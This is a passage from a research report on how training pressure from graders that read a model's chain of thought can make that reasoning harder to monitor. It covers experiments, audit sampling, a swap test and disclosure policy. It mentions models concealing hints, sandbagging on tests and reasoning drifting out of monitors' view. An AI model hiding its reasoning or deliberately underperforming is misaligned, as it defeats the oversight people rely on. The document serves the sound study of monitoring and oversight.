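Training can change one property without changing another. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, recovery training raised monitorability on science questions but did not meaningfully increase controllability after accounting for length. *Learning to Be Monitored* used two scores based on different estimates of the monitor's true positive rate, and these could lead to different conclusions on individual tasks.

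A dose that leaves one property unchanged may therefore still change others. A researcher would need a separate dose-response curve for each property that matters, including some that appear too rarely to measure in a small experiment.

#### Spillover in the comparison arm

A judge that reads only a model's output can change the model's reasoning too. Suppose a model trained without a judge scores 80, one whose judge reads only the output scores 40, and one whose judge reads the full transcript scores 38. The penalty lowers the score by 40 points even when the judge doesn't see the reasoning, and exposing the reasoning lowers it by only 2 more. A developer who compares only the two judged models would miss the 40-point drop and might conclude that letting graders read the reasoning is almost harmless.

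This is why the design needs the program-only arm. The 2-point effect also wouldn't apply to a developer that reduces spillover with reward targeting or separate models for reasoning and output. Hiding the reasoning from the judge might protect that developer's model much better.

### The starting checkpoint's unknown history

The most serious limitation is the checkpoint's earlier training. A researcher who downloads an open-weight reasoning model is usually continuing somebody else's training, and may not know whether earlier graders saw the model's reasoning. All the copies compared in an experiment share this history, so it doesn't create a false difference between them, but it can make a real difference larger or smaller.

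The compression experiment shows how undisclosed earlier training can bias a result. Suppose a researcher had downloaded the model after an undisclosed first hundred steps of compression and then applied another hundred. The science score would have fallen by 0.137. The original model lost 0.177 in its first hundred steps, so the researcher would have underestimated the effect on an uncompressed model by 23%. The error could be much larger in an experiment on exposure. If earlier graders had already taught a model not to mention hints, the "unexposed" arm would only be free of further exposure. Both arms would rarely mention hints, and exposure would look harmless.

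Developers of open-weight models publish more than most about their training, but as of November 2025 their accounts often left out what matters here.

| Model | What the developer has described | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | A language reward and a harmlessness grader that both acted on the reasoning | Whether the language model that judged some of the later training examples read their reasoning |
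| MiniMax-M1 | Heavy training of the reasoning against a reward model | Most details of the warm start |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Filtered warm-start traces, and a final stage of training on 20 kinds of task to improve behaviour and abilities | Whether graders in the final stage read the reasoning |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | Separate expert models for reasoning, chat and agent work, which then taught one final model | What pressure acted on the reasoning of each expert |
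| Llama Nemotron (Nvidia) | Training on checkable answers, followed by training on preferences | Whether the reward model for preferences read the reasoning |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | A severe length penalty that cut reasoning to a paragraph at most, and feedback from AI judges | Whether the judges read the reasoning |

Several of these developers trained on preferences after teaching the model to reason, so the released checkpoint comes after the stage in which a reward model was most likely to read the reasoning. Zhipu's graders may also have treated the reasoning differently in chat, maths and agent work before the company combined the three. If so, experiments on maths and on agent tasks would start from different training histories.

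The starting models in Xiong and colleagues' study have such histories too. DeepSeek trained its 1.5-billion-parameter model on traces from R1, so it may have inherited habits that R1 learned from the language reward. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models on the outputs of its largest one, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), AI2's technical report on its fully open models.

#### Why fully open models are different

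An outsider can look up how the Olmo 3 models were trained and start an experiment from an earlier point in that training. AI2 trained its reasoning models in three stages after pretraining, and published the data and code. The first stage was a warm start on about 2.3 million examples. The second trained the model to favour the better response in each of 200,000 pairs. The third was reinforcement learning with rewards from both programs and language-model judges. A researcher can read the code to find out what input the judges received, change that input, and rerun the third stage from the same checkpoint. Outsiders can't do this if a developer releases only a model's final parameters.

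AI2 has also made it possible to compare different amounts of reinforcement learning on the same model. It trained Olmo 3 Think 32B for 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The longer training raised the model's score on one instruction-following test from 47.6 to 68.1. Both versions share a base model and warm start, so running hint tests and controllability tests on both would show how the results changed as reinforcement learning continued.

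Olmo's training history isn't completely open, however, because AI2 took its example traces from other companies' models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B supplied the reasoning for most of the maths and code examples, and DeepSeek-R1 supplied it for chat and safety. AI2 also removed some traces for excessive repetition or for Chinese political values in the reasoning. In the second stage, the preferred responses came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from a much smaller Qwen3 model, with reasoning included in both. No grader scored the reasoning in that stage, but the training still favoured one model's way of reasoning over another's. Olmo may therefore have inherited whatever Qwen3 learned from Alibaba's graders.

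A model trained on another model's reasoning traces may inherit only some of its behavior. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model scored far higher on Young's hint test than QwQ-32B, one of its main teachers, so it doesn't simply reproduce QwQ's tendency to leave hints unmentioned. But this doesn't show that the traces had no effect, because the two models differ in many other ways.

AI2 mixed reasoning traces into the later part of pretraining, so the finished base model has already been exposed to them. A researcher who wanted less prior exposure would have to start from the checkpoint before that point, which is available. They would also need a new warm start, with traces written by people or by a model whose reasoning no grader had ever read. This would be expensive, and the resulting model would probably be much weaker than a commercial one, but the unexposed arm would be far closer to being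 truly unexposed.

### An effect is not a history

Even a perfect experiment would measure only what exposure does, whereas explaining a gap between two commercial models also requires knowing how much exposure each of them had. If the effect is proportional to the dose and the same in both models, then

$$\text{part of the gap due to exposure} = \text{effect per unit of exposure} \times (\text{exposure}_A - \text{exposure}_B)$$

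Experiments can estimate the first factor but not the second, because the second is a fact about two companies' training runs and can't be learned from experiments on a different model.

Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, controls its chain of thought better than any other current model, and that Gemini models are generally better at this than OpenAI's. Google's small training run makes exposure a possible explanation but doesn't establish it, because the run measured silence about hacking rather than controllability. It also doesn't show how much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own reasoning was shown to graders.

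Suppose a flawless experiment found that full exposure lowers a score by 30 points, and Model A scores 30 points below Model B. Exposure explains the whole gap if graders read all of A's reasoning and none of B's during training, but none of the gap if they read all of both models' reasoning or none of either's. The experiment's result would be the same in every case, so it can't establish how much of the gap exposure explains.

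## What would developers have to disclose, and how could outsiders check and use it?

An outsider who wanted to work out how much of a gap exposure explains would need the following facts about each model.

| What the developer would disclose | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| What each grader received, and what its instructions were | To identify exposure, and to judge whether the grader was likely to penalise candour, reward it or ignore it |
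| The share of episodes in which a grader received the reasoning | To tell a brief accident from a routine practice |
| The task domains affected | To compare exposed and unexposed domains within one model |
| The stage of training | Late training may have more influence on the finished model, and later stages can undo the effects of earlier ones |
| The measured effect of the reasoning on the reward | Exposure that never changes the reward puts no pressure on the reasoning |
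| The total amount of reinforcement learning | To turn a share of episodes into a number of episodes |
| The source of the warm-start traces, and how the developer filtered them | The model may have inherited habits from an older model whose reasoning a grader read |
| The main penalties on outputs | Spillover can change the reasoning even if no grader reads it |

### Why a yes or no is not enough

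Suppose four developers answer only the question "Could graders read this model's reasoning?" Redwood Research roughly estimates that weak effects on reward add up in proportion to their size. On that estimate, multiplying the number of episodes by the share exposed and by the relative effect on reward gives the equivalent number of episodes in which the reasoning fully determined the reward. All figures here are invented.

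| Model | Answer | Episodes | Share exposed | Effect on reward, as a fraction of its total spread | Equivalent episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 million | 20% | 0.0001 | 20 |
| B | yes | 1 million | 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| C | yes | 100 million | 1% | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| D | no | 100 million | none | none | 0 |

Of the three exposed models, Model A had the largest share of exposed episodes but by far the smallest dose. Model C's dose was 5,000 times as large as A's. A researcher with only yes-or-no answers about exposure would group A, B and C together and use D as the unexposed control. But if D's developer warm-started it on C's reasoning traces, D might reveal almost as little in its reasoning as C does.

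Outsiders can't infer the direction of the effect from the dose of training exposure alone, because the direction depends on what the grader rewards. The table of disclosures therefore starts with the graders' instructions.

### Swapping the chain of thought

In a post on Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research suggests a test that a developer could run automatically across its training tasks. The developer changes only the chain of thought in a finished transcript, keeping the actions and final answer the same, and has the same grader score both versions. If the reward changes by more than it does when the grader scores one version twice, the reasoning affects the reward.

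Unlike OpenAI's comparison of graders, this test keeps the prompt the same, and the only noise is the grader's inconsistency, which averages out. If a grader's scores for the same transcript have a standard deviation of half a point on a ten-point scale, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The average difference over 10,000 transcripts then has a standard error of about 0.007 points, so an average shift of 0.05 points would be easy to detect.

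The average difference could be zero even if swapping the reasoning raises some scores and lowers others, so the developer should also check the spread. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7 points when the grader scores the same transcript twice, and 0.9 points after a swap. The reasoning accounts for the increase, and its own contribution has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.9^2 - 0.7^2} \approx 0.57$ points.

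The result depends on what the developer swaps in. A grader might mark down reasoning from an unrelated task just because it looks out of place. This would show that the reasoning affects the score, but not what the grader rewards in ordinary training. A better substitute is another chain of thought that the model wrote for the same task and that led to the same answer. To test rare statements, the developer would have to write them into the transcripts deliberately. If the model mentions power-seeking goals in one chain of thought in a thousand, a thousand random swaps would include only about one example.

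The swap test measures pressure, so a grader that receives the reasoning but ignores it will pass. Detecting exposure requires checking what the grader received.

### Auditing what graders receive

For an audit, somebody opens a random sample of grader inputs, exactly as the training code passed them on, and checks whether they contain the model's reasoning. If a share $p$ of episodes is exposed, the probability that $n$ samples include at least one exposed episode is

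$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Redwood thought that 100 samples would probably have caught the error that affected about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's episodes, and the formula gives a probability above 99.9%. Redwood also warned that the earlier error, which affected under 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's episodes, would have been harder to find. The chance of catching that error with 100 samples would have been about 1% at most.

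| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.27% | 24% | 1,109 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

These figures assume that the auditor always recognises the reasoning and knows that it shouldn't be there. Redwood suspects that miscommunication about whether it should be there may have been part of Anthropic's problem. Even if 100 random samples contain no reasoning, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the exposed share is below about 3%.

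Thirty thousand samples are too many for a person to read, but a program could search them for text from the chain of thought. A developer can also take fewer samples by drawing from each training environment separately, because faults usually lie in the code for particular tasks. Suppose one of a company's 2,000 environments is faulty and supplies 0.01% of all episodes. If the fault exposes the reasoning in every episode, one sample from each environment is certain to find it, so 2,000 samples are enough. Redwood suggests concentrating some of the auditing on influential parts of training, such as the end. If the exposed 0.01% of episodes all fell in the last 1% of the run, they would make up 1% of the episodes there, and about 300 samples from that part would give a 95% chance of finding one.

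Redwood guesses that noticing the larger error when it first occurred would have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching such faults before training would have taken a couple of weeks. It calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation, but the estimates seem plausible for checks this simple. But a company can't draw a representative sample of episodes until it has assembled the full set of environments, so the first model trained on them is the hardest to protect.

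Outsiders can do both checks themselves on a fully open model such as Olmo 3. For commercial models, they depend on the company or on a third party with access to its training records.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed domains

Anthropic's larger error affected only some kinds of task, such as office work, so one reader of Redwood's post wondered whether the model's control over its chain of thought differed between those tasks and software engineering. This comparison is promising because one model's size or architecture alone can't explain a difference between two domains. But the tasks themselves could explain it, for example if office work calls for less written reasoning than coding and so leaves a monitor with less to read.

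To allow for this, a researcher could measure the same gap in a model whose reasoning no grader read. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The scores below are invented.

| | Office work | Coding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model exposed only in office work | 55 | 75 | −20 |
| Unexposed model | 70 | 80 | −10 |

The unexposed model scores 10 points lower on office work than on coding, so the researcher attributes 10 points of the other model's gap to the tasks and the remaining 10 to exposure:

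$$(55 - 75) - (70 - 80) = -10$$

The calculation assumes that the two models would have had the same gap if neither had been exposed. That is more plausible for successive models from one company than for models from different companies. Even so, a new model may improve much more at coding than at office work, and its reasoning may therefore change differently in the two domains.

The effect of exposure may also carry over from one domain to another, because the same parameters produce the reasoning in both. Suppose exposure lowered the office score by 15 points and the coding score by 5. The researcher's estimate of −10 would then understate the drop in the office score. If the effect carried over completely, both scores would fall by 15 points and the estimate would be zero.

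Spillover weakens the design further, because graders in the "unexposed" domain still score outputs, and this can change the reasoning too. If a preference model judges the office work while a program runs tests on the code, spillover is likely to be stronger in office work. This difference isn't a problem if both models had the same output graders. But if the company introduced a stricter preference model for office work at about the same time as the fault, the researcher would mistake its spillover for an effect of exposure.

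For Mythos Preview, a researcher would also struggle to find a suitable control. Opus 4.6 had the same fault, so a comparison with it would measure only the effect of additional exposure. Anthropic also shows outsiders summaries of its recent models' reasoning, so only the company or someone with special access could run the tests on the original text. A clear difference between domains would still be good evidence that exposure had an effect, but finding no difference would be hard to interpret, because exposure might have done nothing or its effects might have spread to other domains.

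### Reporting results or reporting causes

Most proposals ask developers to report how monitorable their models are, but few ask them to report what graders could read. In a 2025 position paper signed by researchers from several leading companies, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, along with their methods and limitations. They also suggested that companies document any decision to deploy a model with a less monitorable architecture. They listed the effects of training pressure as an open research question, but did not ask companies to report that pressure.

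The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, takes a similar position. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends standard evaluations, with results in model cards "as appropriate", and a general preference against training chains of thought to "look nice". The Forum declines to recommend publishing the reasoning itself, because companies might then face pressure to tidy it up for the public.

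OpenAI has done part of this. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) promised to include monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remains an important part of the company's safety strategy. They added results for four earlier models and released most of their test data and the code for their metric. Outsiders can use these to compare models whose reasoning they can read, but the results don't explain why one model scores lower than another.

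The best case against asking developers to disclose causes, such as training pressure on the chain of thought, comes from Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They rated 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Optimisation pressure on the chain of thought scored 5 for informativeness but 1 for external verifiability, and its total of 12 out of 25 was among the lowest. Giving qualified third parties access to the raw reasoning scored 22. Davies and Bearman conclude that companies should mainly report measured results, which outsiders can check more easily and which reveal less about commercially sensitive training methods. They acknowledge that the ratings are partly a matter of judgment, because they defined only the ends of the scale and did not have several people score the disclosures independently.

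Their argument is sound if the aim is to notice that monitorability is falling. A regulator deciding whether to trust a monitor needs to know how well it works, whatever the reason. But test results for finished models can't explain the decline, because they can't separate the effect of exposure from that of scale. The low mark for verifiability also reflects what someone without access could check. An inspector who could draw grader inputs from the training records and run the swap test would have to trust the company much less, but would still have to trust that the records were complete.

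They also suggest that companies publish faithfulness scores from before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. This would help with attribution and reveal little about training methods. The change in scores would combine the effects of everything the company did in post-training, but an outsider could at least see whether a model was already hard to monitor before post-training or became so during it.

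Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) goes further and asks companies to share evidence, perhaps every six months, on how monitorability varies with both architecture and training method. The evidence would cover internal prototypes as well as released models. Third-party experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, with redactions to protect intellectual property. The experts might be able to verify claims about architecture without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. The same approach could work for claims about graders.

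### What European regulators can see

In Europe, a regulator may already receive some of this information. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office. Constantin describes this requirement as turning the 2025 position paper's request into a formal filing. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the law.

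The report has to include a high-level description of the model's training method and data, and of how these differ from those of the company's other models. It also has to cover developments that affect whether safety measures still work, and the code's example is a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. Companies have to describe their safety measures and their limitations. One measure the code suggests is filtering unfaithful chains of thought out of the training data, so a company that did this would have to describe the filter. The requirements for the report don't specifically mention what graders could read, and a company could probably meet the requirement on training methods without disclosing it.

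The AI Office receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The company publishes a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information from that summary. If a company discovers something that materially undermines its case for the model's safety, it has to update the report and record what changed. Accidental grading of the model's reasoning might qualify if that case relied on reading the reasoning. The Commission's powers to request information and access to models were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office could therefore ask a company about its graders, but outside researchers might not learn the answer.

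### Commercial secrecy and confidential review

The total amount of reinforcement learning is the hardest item to get, because competitors could use it to estimate a company's spending and methods. Redwood Research calls it the most important fact missing from OpenAI's report on accidental grading. A company that has published the percentage of episodes exposed can't also publish the number exposed without revealing the total. For example, if 15 million episodes were exposed and they made up 1.5% of the total, there were a billion episodes.

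A company could instead give a range, such as 10 to 100 million exposed episodes, or say how its number compares with the number in a public experiment. Even a range that wide would help, because doses may differ by factors of thousands. OpenAI has already published such a comparison with its own dose experiments.

Confidential disclosure to a third-party reviewer would allow more precise work. The reviewer could combine the exact figures with experimental results and publish only the conclusion, for instance that exposure probably accounts for less than 2 points of a 14-point gap. Developers have shared sensitive material with outsiders before. Davies and Bearman report that companies gave METR the raw reasoning of internal models for a pilot risk assessment, and that Google DeepMind may grant similar access where an assessment needs it. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share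 architectural details of a model with evaluators if those details were highly relevant to risk, but it also warned about leaks.

A reviewer who only reads a company's account can't find errors that the company has missed, so a useful review would let the reviewer sample grader inputs. Reviewers can also improve what the public sees, as Redwood did with OpenAI's report.

Redwood has also warned campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning. A company could pass every audit of its graders and still have a model that is hard to monitor, because of inherited traces and spillover. A narrow reporting rule might even make matters worse if a developer responded by moving a penalty from the reasoning to the output and then reported no exposure. This is a good reason to ask developers about warm-start traces and output penalties too, and for them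 to keep publishing monitorability scores alongside the account of training.

### What to write when exposure is unknown

Most researchers will have to publish without these disclosures. They can still report useful findings if they limit each claim to what their data support.

| Claim that depends on undisclosed training | Claim that the same data could support |
|---|---|
| Larger models are less faithful | The larger models in this sample acknowledged fewer hints on this test |
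| This architecture makes reasoning harder to monitor | The two models with this architecture scored lower than the other ten, and grader access is unknown for nine of the twelve |
| Exposure does not explain the gap | Exposure would have to lower scores by at least 30 points to explain the whole gap |
| Reinforcement learning lowers controllability | Controllability fell between these two checkpoints of this model |

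A descriptive ranking should name the exact model versions, the hints and the monitor. A paper that discusses causes should also give the range of effects compatible with the data and state which assumptions narrow it. For example, if exposure is unknown for nine of twelve models, there are only 512 ways to fill in the missing yes-or-no answers. A researcher can rerun the regression for each and report how much the estimated effect of scale varies, although this treats all exposed models as equally exposed.

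Comparisons between checkpoints of one model are the strongest option, but a flaw in the metric can look like a drop in monitorability, which a researcher might then blame on a grader. Guan and colleagues saw such a drop late in a training run on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. For each problem they sampled 30 answers with a cue and 30 without, and kept the problem if the cue seemed to increase sandbagging. A cue with no real effect will seem to increase it about half the time by chance. As training went on, the cue's real effect faded, and the score increasingly reflected problems on which the model wasn't sandbagging. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is clearly above zero and calculate the score from the rest. With this method, too few problems remained after about step 600 to report a score, and the apparent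 drop disappeared.

A paper's table of models should have a column for training exposure of reasoning, with the source and date of each entry, because companies have revised their accounts of it months after release.

| Model | Could graders read the reasoning? | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes: a harmlessness grader and a language reward | Developer's paper, 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, in at least 5.1% of episodes | Developer's risk report, August 2026 |
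| GPT-5.5 | No | Developer's statement, 2026 |
| Qwen3 | Unknown for the final stage of training | Review of the developer's publications, November 2025 |

Researchers should analyze "unknown" as a separate category rather than count it as "no". If they drop the models whose exposure is unknown, they will be left mainly with models from companies that looked for the problem and published what they found.
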